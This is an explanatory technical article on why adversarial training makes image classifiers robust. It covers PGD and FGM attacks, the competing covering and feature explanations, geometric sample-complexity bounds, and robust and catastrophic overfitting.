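# Why adversarial training makes neural networks robust: competing explanations and proved bounds

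## What is adversarial training, and what has to be explained?

Adversarial training is a method for making a neural network give the right answer even when someone has altered its input to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "dog" or "truck". In ordinary training, also called clean training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the network labels a set of example pictures correctly. In adversarial training, before each adjustment, a second algorithm attacks the network by searching for a small change to the picture that increases the network's error. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the network more likely to give the changed picture its original label. The resulting networks withstand many attacks that reduce the accuracy of clean-trained networks to zero. Researchers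 still disagree about why this robustness extends to pictures outside the training set.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a network can mislabel a picture nearly identical to one it labels correctly, contrary to an assumption that usually went unstated. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong label, and they called the changed pictures adversarial examples. The direction of a change mattered much more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, yet a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes found by optimisation, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to 0%.

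### The objective and one step of training

Whether a network is robust depends on which changes count. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, fix this in advance with a perturbation set $S$: the attacker may add any vector $\delta$ in $S$ to the input $x$. Usually $S$ holds every $\delta$ whose size, in some norm, is at most a limit ε. Two norms dominate the literature:

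$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

An ℓ∞ limit caps the change to each pixel, so the attacker can alter every pixel slightly. An ℓ2 limit caps the total change, which the attacker can concentrate on a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, a common choice is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, which allows a change of up to eight of the 256 brightness levels in either direction. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) also uses this limit. Neither norm captures what a person would count as the same picture, but both are easy to compute with.

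Adversarial training then aims at the weights $\theta$ that do best against the worst allowed change:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from $y$. The inner maximum is an attack on the network with its weights held fixed. The outer minimum is training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice an attack algorithm approximates it.

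The cheapest such algorithm is the fast gradient method (FGM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced in its ℓ∞ form. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

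For ℓ2 the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and, after each one, brings the result back to the nearest point of the perturbation set (the operation $\Pi$):

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, one step of training went as follows.

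1. Take a batch of training pictures and move each to a random point within its perturbation set.
2. Run seven steps of PGD on each picture, with a step size of two brightness levels and a limit of eight, against the network as it currently stands.
3. Hold the attacked pictures fixed, compute the gradient of the loss on them with respect to the weights, and update the weights.
4. Throw the attacked pictures away. When the same picture comes round again the network has changed, and so the attack starts afresh.

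It isn't obvious that step 3 makes progress on the min-max problem, since the worst perturbation changes as the weights change. Danskin's theorem guarantees a descent direction if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack finds the true maximum, but neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues report that the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily anyway, though this doesn't prove that training converges.

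### How small changes add up

A linear classifier shows why a limit of eight brightness levels gives an attacker so much room. Suppose the classifier computes a score $w\cdot x + b$ and picks the class by its sign. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score by $w\cdot\delta$. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full distance ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and the shift is

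$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, the absolute weights sum to 30.72, and an attack with ε = 8/255 moves the score by about 0.96, although each number contributes only about 0.0003. If the noise is random instead, with a coin toss deciding whether each number goes up or down by 8/255, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

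Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples mainly to this sum, which grows with the number of pixels even when the largest change to any one pixel stays fixed. A linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s went from 1.6% error to 99% under FGM at ε = 0.25. For a linear model, the inner maximum has a closed form. With labels $y = \pm 1$, the worst-case margin is $y(w\cdot x + b) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so adversarial training is ordinary training with ε times the sum of the absolute weights subtracted from each example's margin.

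Deep networks aren't linear across the whole perturbation set, though. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption of linearity by dividing the path from a picture to its FGM counterpart into stretches on which the network is exactly linear. The path crossed many of these stretches, and tended to cross more than a path in a random direction. The linear example therefore explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one, but it poorly describes what a deep network computes along the path.

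### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

Claims about adversarial training often confuse different measurements. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) distinguishes error under a given attack from error under the worst possible attack. The loss during training should be distinguished from both.

The loss on attacked training data is what the algorithm pushes down: the average of $L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i)$ over the training pictures, with whatever $\delta_i$ the attack found. Accuracy under attack is the share of test pictures that the network still labels correctly after a particular attack has done its work. Robust accuracy is stricter, the share of test pictures for which *no* $\delta$ in $S$ produces a wrong label:

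$$\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{for all } \delta\in S:\ \text{the network labels } x+\delta \text{ as } y\big].$$

Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures labelled correctly, can never be lower than this, because $\delta = 0$ always belongs to $S$.

An attack can fail because it searched badly, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Measured accuracy falls as attacks get stronger. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% clean accuracy, but 56.1% under FGM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Their MNIST network fell from 95.6% under FGM to 89.3% under 100 steps of PGD with twenty restarts. The usual remedy is to run several attacks and count a picture as safe only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them. Robey compares against AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. Even an ensemble gives only an upper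 bound. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes a given prediction.

A low training loss can be even more misleading, depending on the attack used in training. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGM at a large ε, the networks fitted the narrow range of perturbations that FGM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) reports a similar result for a network trained with FGM at ε = 8 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 object classes. The network had 66.21% clean accuracy but only 0.01% accuracy under PGD, the same as a network with clean training. The same recipe on CIFAR-10 did give real robustness, with 34.25% accuracy under PGD.

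### The puzzle

Adversarial training with a good attack makes networks much more robust. In Zhang and Zhu's 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, a network trained on clean pictures had 94.52% accuracy on clean data and 0% under PGD attack. Adversarial training with PGD at the usual limit gave 86.27% and 44.81%. The loss of clean accuracy does not by itself explain the robustness, because a network they deliberately underfitted on clean pictures reached 86.79% on clean data and still scored 0% under attack. Robey's 2024 dissertation reports a training method that improved on earlier ones in both clean and robust accuracy, though increasing its emphasis on robustness still lowered clean accuracy.

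Adversarial training produces those results using a tiny fraction of the allowed variants of each training picture. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, each made up of 3,072 numbers. Each number can take up to 17 values within eight brightness levels of the original, so one picture has roughly $10^{3780}$ allowed variants. A run that goes through the data 200 times updates the weights on 200 of them. Neither the test pictures nor their variants appear in training, and an evaluator may attack them with an algorithm that wasn't used in training. For example, PGD with a different loss function, from the security researchers Carlini and Wagner, left the Mądry network's accuracy at 46.8%, close to the 45.8% under ordinary PGD.

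More variety in the training data doesn't explain the robustness by itself. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST in 2014. A clean-trained network misclassified 89.4% of FGM examples, and adversarial training cut this to 17.9%. Networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size misclassified 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The choice of training perturbations therefore matters, and part of how the network learns to respond to them must carry over to other perturbations and images.

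### Two explanations

According to the covering explanation, adversarial training works by teaching the network to give the correct label throughout the region around each training point. Training doesn't have to include every one of the enormous number of variants in that region, because if the attack finds the worst point and the network gets it right, the network gets every other point right too. Random noise fails because it almost never lands on the bad points. Some evidence supports the premise that PGD comes close to the worst point. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random positions around each of five pictures per dataset and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They grant that isolated worse points could exist where following gradients doesn't reach them. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted that a network with a hidden layer,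 unlike a linear one, can be constant near each training point and still give different outputs at different training points.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) turned the idea into a formal model in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, mostly to criticise it. Their idealised learner returns the correct label everywhere in a ball around each training point and may do anything elsewhere. A new picture is sure to be protected only if its own neighbourhood lies inside balls of the right class, which requires a very dense training set. Taken strictly, covering therefore predicts robustness on the training pictures but little on new ones. To predict more, it needs an extra assumption about how networks label points between the balls, and much of the dispute is about whether that assumption implicitly relies on the other explanation.

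The feature explanation concerns which properties of the input a network relies on. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function $f$ that maps an input to a number, scaled to have mean zero and unit variance. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for each input, $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\delta\in S} y f(x+\delta)] > 0$. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Clean training does not distinguish between the two kinds, whereas the adversarial loss penalises a network for relying on features that an attacker can reverse.

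To see the mechanism in the linear classifier, suppose one input value equals $+0.5$ or $-0.5$ and agrees in sign with the label $y$ 90% of the time. The other 3,071 values are faint, each with mean $0.02y$ and independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sign of their average matches the label about 99% of the time, so clean training will use them. An attacker with ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 can shift the mean of every faint value to the wrong side of zero, which reduces the accuracy from the faint values alone to about 10%. Any weight on a faint value now lowers the worst-case margin given above on average, so the best weight is zero. The resulting classifier relies on the single strong value and is right 90% of the time, attacked or not. It is equally robust on new inputs, which had no ball around them in training, because the faint values no longer affect the score.

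Other researchers accept the general idea but disagree about which features change. Zhang and Zhu argue that adversarial training makes networks rely less on the texture of objects and more on their shape. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that the network neither gains new features nor drops old ones. They argue instead that clean training leaves a small, dense mixture of many features in each neuron's weights, and that adversarial training removes most of it.

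The two explanations also lead to different predictions about kinds of perturbation absent from training. If adversarial training works only by covering the perturbation set, protection should stop near the edge of that set. A network trained on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 would have no particular defence against an attacker who changes one pixel by half its range, since that change lies far outside the set. If training instead changes which features the network uses, some protection should carry over to any perturbation that acts through the discarded features, but not to perturbations that disturb the features the network kept. Successful transfer is therefore stronger evidence against strict covering than failed transfer is against the feature explanation.

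If covering explains the robustness, the network could keep all its old features and make local corrections near the training points, provided it has enough spare capacity for a more intricate decision boundary. Under the feature explanation, the features themselves must change, and researchers can look for that change. Goodfellow and colleagues saw an early sign of it in 2014, when the weights of their adversarially trained network were more localised and easier to interpret than those of the network trained on clean data.

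Adversarial examples need not all share one mechanism. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some do not exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in one particular set of weights that correspond to no property of the data. Discarding non-robust features would not obviously remove these blind spots, but correcting the network's output around the training points might, at least near those points.

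## Could adversarial training work by covering the space of perturbations?

Adversarial training reaches only a tiny fraction of each picture's allowed variants, even if we count every step of the attack. Taking ten PGD steps on each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and repeating this 200 times, produces 50,000 × 200 × 10 = $10^8$ points. The ℓ∞ perturbation set around a single picture is a cube in 3,072 dimensions, which has $2^{3072}$ corners, or about $10^{925}$. FGM nearly always lands on a corner, and the worst perturbation for a linear classifier is a corner. Even if all $10^8$ points were corners of one picture's cube, the attack would miss almost all of that cube's corners.

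Covering therefore depends on the network classifying the worst points correctly, and training searches for those points only around the training pictures. Whether the regions around those pictures give a new picture any protection is a geometric question, which Khoury and Hadfield-Menell answered for their idealised learner.

### A learner that is right only inside the balls

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that the inputs of each class lie on a smooth surface, the class manifold. Its dimension $k$ is much lower than the dimension $d$ of the input space. The difference $d-k$, called the codimension, counts the independent directions that lead off the surface. They then define:

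- **Decision axis:** the points whose nearest points on the data manifold belong to two or more classes at once. For two parallel planes, this is the plane halfway between them.
- **Reach ($r$):** the shortest distance from the data manifold to the decision axis. For parallel planes 2 apart, $r = 1$.
- **ε-tube:** every point within ε of the data manifold, and so everything an attacker could produce from any natural input.

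A classifier is robust if it labels the whole tube correctly. When ε is smaller than $r$, such a classifier exists, because the decision axis is a boundary that never enters the tube. (The axis depends on the norm, so the best boundary against ℓ2 attacks may not be the best against ℓ∞ attacks.) *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that, in four image datasets, pictures of different classes are separated by 3 to 7 times the usual attack limit. This suggests that real pictures leave enough room for a robust boundary and that the difficulty is learning one, although the measurement covers only the pictures in the datasets.

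Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume that their idealised learner, $\mathcal{L}$, correctly classifies every point in a ball of radius $r$ around each training point. Inside these balls, the assumption favours adversarial training, since $r$ is larger than ε and no attack has to find the worst point.

Theorem 3 gives a density of training points that is enough for robustness. Call the training set a δ-cover if every point of the data manifold lies within δ of a training point. An attacked input $q$ lies at most ε from the manifold, so some training point $x$ of the right class lies within $\varepsilon + \delta$ of $q$. The learner $\mathcal{L}$ is sure to be right if this distance is at most $r$, which requires

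$$\delta \le r - \varepsilon.$$

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, can manage with less. It needs only that $x$ be closer to $q$ than any training point of another class. Every other class lies at least $2r - \varepsilon$ away, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon + \delta \le 2r - \varepsilon$, or

$$\delta \le 2(r - \varepsilon).$$

A factor of two in spacing becomes exponential in the number of samples. Theorem 4 shows this for two flat, parallel $k$-dimensional plates set 2 apart. On a flat plate the offset to the side and the offset away from the plate are perpendicular, so $q$ lies within $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2+\delta^2}$ of a training point. The learner $\mathcal{L}$ then needs $\delta \le \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}$ and the nearest-neighbour classifier needs $\delta \le 2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$. The number of points in a δ-cover grows as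 $\delta^{-k}$, so the ratio of the training-set sizes is

$$\frac{|X_{\mathcal{L}}|}{|X_{\text{nn}}|} = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}}\right)^k = \left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}}\right)^k \ge 2^{k/2}.$$

For $k = 20$, the ball-only learner needs at least 1,024 times as many samples. It follows that, for some data manifolds, another algorithm needs exponentially fewer samples than $\mathcal{L}$ (Theorem 2). A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019), gives the ratio only up to a constant factor. This is safer because the volume argument behind the ratio determines the sample sizes only up to a constant.

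### How little of the tube the balls contain

Theorem 5 compares volumes. Let $X^\varepsilon$ be the union of the balls of radius ε around the training points and $\mathcal{M}^\varepsilon$ the tube of the same radius. In the ℓ2 norm, and for ε small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself,

$$\frac{\text{vol}\,X^\varepsilon}{\text{vol}\,\mathcal{M}^\varepsilon} \le \pi^{k/2}\,\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d-k}{2}+1\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d}{2}+1\right)}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^k\,|X|}{\text{vol}_k\,\mathcal{M}}.$$

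The proof gets the numerator by adding up the volumes of the balls as if none overlapped. It bounds the tube's volume from below by attaching a $(d-k)$-dimensional ball to every point of the surface. With $|X|$ fixed, the share of the tube that the balls cover goes to zero as the codimension grows.

Take a flat square of area 1, so $k = 2$, in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. Place 100 training points on it in a 10-by-10 grid and let ε = 0.1. No point of the square is more than 0.071 from a training point, so the balls cover the square completely. For $k=2$ the ratio of gamma functions reduces to $2/d$, and the bound on the share of the tube becomes

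$$\frac{2\pi}{3072}\times\frac{0.1^2\times 100}{1} \approx 0.002.$$

The balls therefore contain at most about 0.2% of the tube. There are 3,070 directions leading off the square, and in so many dimensions nearly all of the tube's volume lies next to its outer wall. A typical point of the tube is about 0.09997 from the nearest spot on the square, so it falls within 0.1 of a training point only if that training point lies within about 0.003 of that spot.

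Theorem 6 turns this into a bound on the number of balls needed. Covering a $k$-dimensional plate takes a number of balls that doesn't depend on $d$, but covering its tube takes a number that grows at least as fast as $(d-k)^{k/2}$. For example, a single ball of radius 1 covers the unit square, but in 3,072 dimensions the tube of radius 1 around the square needs at least 489 such balls. This bound allows the balls to be centred anywhere. If the centres must lie on the square, as training points do, no finite number is enough, because a point at distance 1 from the square is covered only by the ball centred at the nearest point of the square.

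These volumes can exaggerate the problem, though, because they depend heavily on the radius of the balls. In the example with 100 training points, every point of the tube is within 0.1 of the square, and every point of the square is within 0.071 of a training point. Balls of radius 0.171 would therefore contain the whole tube, while balls of radius 0.1 contain almost none of it. If the other classes are far enough away, training at a somewhat larger limit than the attacker's would close the gap. The number of training points needed is a harder problem. A grid with the same spacing takes $10^k$ points on a $k$-dimensional cube of side 1, so even $k = 20$ would require $10^{20}$ training pictures.

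### What a network does outside the balls

All of this assumes that the learner may do anything outside the balls. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell make this condition explicit, saying that adversarial training is sample-inefficient if correctness inside the balls is the *only* guarantee. A real network is more constrained, because the same weights produce its output everywhere and a change that corrects one region also alters the output in others.

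Their own example of parallel plates shows how much this can matter. A flat boundary halfway between the plates is correct on the entire tube for every ε below 1. A learner that picks the linear boundary with the widest margin finds it from two training points that face each other, for any $k$, while $\mathcal{L}$ needs a number of points exponential in $k$. The theorems count against pure covering, the view that correctness around the training points is enough. They do not give a lower bound on the data that an adversarially trained network needs. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues withstood PGD on nearly half of the test images, while a ball-only learner with such a sparse training set guarantees essentially nothing about the test images.

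Extrapolation can also be poor, however. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on two planes of side 20, set 2 apart, in spaces of varying dimension. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units, more than enough for a nearly perfect boundary. They were trained using PGD at ε = 1 on 450 grid points that form a 1-cover. Attacks smaller than ε = 1 still succeeded, and more easily as the codimension grew. Denser grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points helped, especially in low codimension, but the networks remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

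This result may not confirm the theory, because the networks were probably wrong even *inside* the balls, where adversarial training is supposed to have fixed the labels. The grid of 6,498 points is a 0.25-cover, for which the ball-only learner is right up to $\varepsilon = \sqrt{1-0.25^2} \approx 0.97$ in any codimension. Yet the 2019 paper reports that the denser grids brought no notable improvement in high codimension. An appendix to the 2018 paper suggests a likely cause. The gradient of the trained network's loss was nearly zero around the planes, so PGD made little progress towards the boundary. FGM, and an attack that repeats FGM in small steps, ignore the size of the gradient and did reach the boundary. The networks had fitted the attack used in training, much as networks trained with FGM at a large ε had done in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

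### Giving the attack a larger region

On MNIST at ε = 0.5, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on perturbations that reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0%. But those perturbations came from an attack on the networks. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed an attack against the nearest-neighbour classifier, that attack fooled the classifier but not the network. These results therefore don't establish that a nearest-neighbour classifier could replace the network.

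Their 2019 paper keeps the network and borrows the regions that nearest-neighbour classification uses. The Voronoi cell of a training point $x$ is the set of all inputs closer to $x$ than to any other training point. Adversarial training with Voronoi constraints searches this cell, instead of a ball of fixed size, for the worst perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\hat{x}\,\in\,\text{Vor}(x)} L(\theta, \hat{x}, y)\Big].$$

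The cells fill the whole space without overlapping, and where the training points are dense, the cells stretch far out in the directions perpendicular to the data manifold. They also remove the need to choose ε, because cells are larger where other classes are farther away. In practice, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell approximate the search. The attack follows the gradient from $x$ and stops when the next step would bring it closer to a training point of another class than to $x$. To save time, it checks only the ten nearest training points in each other class.

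They compared the two kinds of training by average accuracy over a range of attack sizes, where 1 is perfect. On the parallel planes, the Voronoi version scored 0.99 against 0.94 for ordinary adversarial training in codimension 10, and 0.92 against 0.87 in codimension 500. On MNIST, the two methods were almost equal up to ε = 0.3, the limit at which Mądry and colleagues had trained their network. At ε = 0.4, the Voronoi version had 76.3% accuracy and the older network had 2.6%. The average scores were 0.81 for the Voronoi version and 0.67 for the older network, but ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.4 scored 0.76, so much of the Voronoi version's advantage on MNIST comes from the older network's training limit.

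On CIFAR-10 both methods scored 0.29. The Voronoi version did better against large perturbations and worse on clean images. If the small size of the balls were the main limit on robustness, the larger Voronoi cells should have helped most clearly on a difficult dataset like this one. The tie is weak evidence that something else limits robustness on CIFAR-10, but the simplified search may also have explored only a small part of each cell. All these scores come from FGM and its repeated version, so stronger attacks could lower them.

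### Dimples in the decision boundary

To explain how covering could protect new pictures, we need an account of what happens between the training points. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose one in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, where they divide clean training into two phases. During the first few passes through the data, the decision boundary moves close to the entire data manifold and stays there. Training then bends the boundary slightly to one side or the other, forming shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. Because the boundary remains close to the manifold, a short step perpendicular to the manifold crosses it, which would explain why adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise.

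They argue that adversarial training "just deepens the dimples". Suppose an attack moves a picture by ε to reach the boundary and by another ε to get well past it. Training restores the original label at that point, so the dimple has to become about 2ε deeper. Deeper dimples require sharper turns between neighbouring examples of different classes, and the boundary may miss some small clusters. This would explain the loss of clean accuracy. A gently bent dimple can also span several training examples and the space between them, which would extend the protection to new pictures.

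This is a covering explanation with an added assumption about how networks interpolate. Shamir and colleagues contrast it with the feature explanation. In their view, clean and adversarial training produce similar decision boundaries, and the network doesn't learn to use essentially different properties of the input. They also call the two explanations complementary, since directions off the manifold may correspond to non-robust features.

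Several measurements support this account of clean training. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell quickly during the first few passes through the training data and then stopped falling. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained clean networks on two concentric circles and found that between 88% and 97% of FGM perturbations lay within 10° of perpendicular to the data, depending on the codimension. Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and restricted PGD to directions on or off that manifold. The off-manifold attack succeeded with changes only slightly larger than those of unrestricted PGD, while the on-manifold attack needed much larger changes that visibly altered the content, such as turning a plane into a bird by recolouring it and shortening its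 wings.

There is less evidence that adversarial training deepens the dimples, mainly a comparison between two small networks in a three-dimensional input space, one of them trained with a single-step ℓ2 attack. Shamir and colleagues also suggest that training on random noise deepens the dimples, because most random directions lead off the manifold. But in the 2014 experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, noise training barely reduced the error under FGM. This result is compatible with the model if noise deepens the dimples only slightly, which could happen because a random perturbation moves very little in any one direction, including the one that crosses the boundary.

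A newer finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that only the depth of the dimples changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) examines the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class, including inputs that look like noise to people. Across 18 networks, robust accuracy was higher where these sets had fewer dimensions, though even the most robust networks accepted exponentially more inputs for a class than people would. This correlation suggests that networks that differ in robustness also differ far from the training data, outside both the balls and the dimples, but it doesn't establish what adversarial training changed in any one network.

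### Errors on the data manifold itself

The tube and the dimples both place adversarial examples off the data manifold, but adversarial examples can also occur on it. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a task whose manifold is known exactly. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere an input comes from. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million unperturbed points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD from random points, returning the result to the sphere after every step so that the correct label stayed the same. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner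 sphere were 1.25 apart.

Their Theorem 5.1 explains how errors can be so rare and yet so near. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies. In $n$ dimensions, whatever the model, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The arrangement that keeps errors farthest from a typical point is to gather them all in one cap around a pole. In high dimensions almost all of a sphere's area lies close to its equator, so even a cap with a tiny share of the area reaches nearly that far. With $n = 500$, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million only raises it to about 0.23. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related result: on a high-dimensional sphere, almost every point lies a short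 step from any set that isn't too small.

It is debatable how far this undermines the off-manifold account. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell object that the spheres were under-sampled, since 50 million points are very few for a surface of 499 dimensions. In their own experiments with circles, off-manifold errors appeared even with dense samples. The ideal boundary, halfway between the spheres, is 0.15 from each one. An attacker limited to perturbations smaller than 0.15 would usually fail to reach an error 0.18 away along the sphere, and would have to look off it.

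Two methods also extrapolate on the spheres without covering the space, because their form suits the task. Gilmer and colleagues trained a second network whose hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid centred on the origin. With the same 50 million points, it learned a boundary with no errors anywhere on either sphere. A ball-only learner would need more than $10^{400}$ training points to guarantee this. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) achieves near-perfect robustness on the spheres from a modest number of points by using the distances between them. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius $R$ are almost always about $R\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the distances from a new input to the training points show which sphere it lies on.

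A network with a suitable form could still learn a boundary that allowed errors. Trained on only one million points, the squaring network made no errors on 20 million random inputs, but 325 of the 500 coefficients that set the shape of its ellipsoid were outside the range that excludes errors. Gilmer and colleagues also started the network from an error-free boundary and continued training it on clean inputs. The average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. Minimizing the average loss over typical inputs can therefore undo a network's existing robustness. This is a reason to train on the worst case that doesn't depend on covering the space of perturbations.

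Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raises robustness while clean accuracy falls. If the theorem carried over to pictures, a network could become significantly more robust only by reducing its error on clean inputs. Gilmer and colleagues found much more room on MNIST than on the spheres to improve robustness without reducing error. An ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error had an average ℓ2 distance of 1.3 to the nearest error, but they could construct a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data at an average distance of 6.59. On real pictures, then, adversarial training can move errors away from typical inputs without reducing the error rate.

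## How much of the training is memorisation?

A network has memorised a training picture if it labels the picture correctly but would mislabel it if it had been left out of the training set. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that adversarial training can fit completely random labels, although convergence depends on the training algorithm. Random labels carry no information about other pictures, so a network can learn to give the region around each training picture that picture's label purely by memorisation.

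### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) continued adversarial training well past the point where test robustness peaks. On CIFAR-10 they trained for 200 passes through the data, using ten steps of PGD, and cut the size of the weight updates tenfold after 100 and 150 passes. Test accuracy under PGD rose to 56.8% shortly after the first cut and then fell to 48.6%, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. They call this robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets they tried.

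| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | PGD accuracy, peak | PGD accuracy, end | Clean accuracy, peak | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 63.0% | 49.5% |

In the table, "peak" means the point of highest accuracy under PGD. On the three smaller datasets, clean accuracy rose slightly after the peak, so testing only on clean pictures would not have revealed the drop in accuracy under PGD. The final ImageNet figures are less certain because accuracy fluctuated widely between training passes.

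Stopping training when robust accuracy peaks avoids the later decline, and 1,000 held-out pictures are enough to find the peak. Other remedies, such as penalising large weights or masking out parts of the training pictures, did no better than early stopping when training ran to the end. Much of the apparent progress in training methods came from early stopping. When Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its peak, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, against a reported 56.6% for TRADES, a newer method that balances clean error against stability under attack. Wider networks also overfitted, but they reached higher peaks, so spare capacity isn't harmful in itself.

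Strict covering can't explain why the network loses robustness on new pictures late in training. A learner that only fills in the balls around its training pictures doesn't lose protection elsewhere by filling them in more completely. The network's labels outside the balls must have become less robust while its accuracy inside them improved. A covering explanation with an added assumption about interpolation might account for this. In the dimpled-manifold model of Shamir and colleagues, for example, a deeper dimple around one awkward picture could bend the boundary towards new pictures nearby.

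### Catastrophic overfitting

A more abrupt failure, called catastrophic overfitting, can occur in fast adversarial training, which uses a single-step attack to save time. At first the network also becomes robust to PGD, but then its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to almost zero. It then resists only the attack used in training, like the FGM-trained networks of Mądry and colleagues.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, connects the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, for which the attack step fails to mislead the network. Training on these examples distorts the decision boundary, which produces more of them. The network comes to rely on what Lin calls pseudo-robust shortcuts, which defeat the single-step attack without providing real robustness. With perturbations limited to 16/255, the collapse came in the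 ninth pass through the training data. Suppressing the abnormal examples prevented it.

Lin argues that catastrophic and robust overfitting both involve excessive memorisation of particular training patterns, but the two need different tests. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack on the training pictures reveals catastrophic overfitting, whereas robust overfitting shows only on new pictures. Preventing one doesn't prevent the other. For example, when Rice's team reduced the FGM step from 10/255 to 7/255, catastrophic overfitting didn't occur, but test accuracy under PGD still fell from 46.3% to 40.2% with long training.

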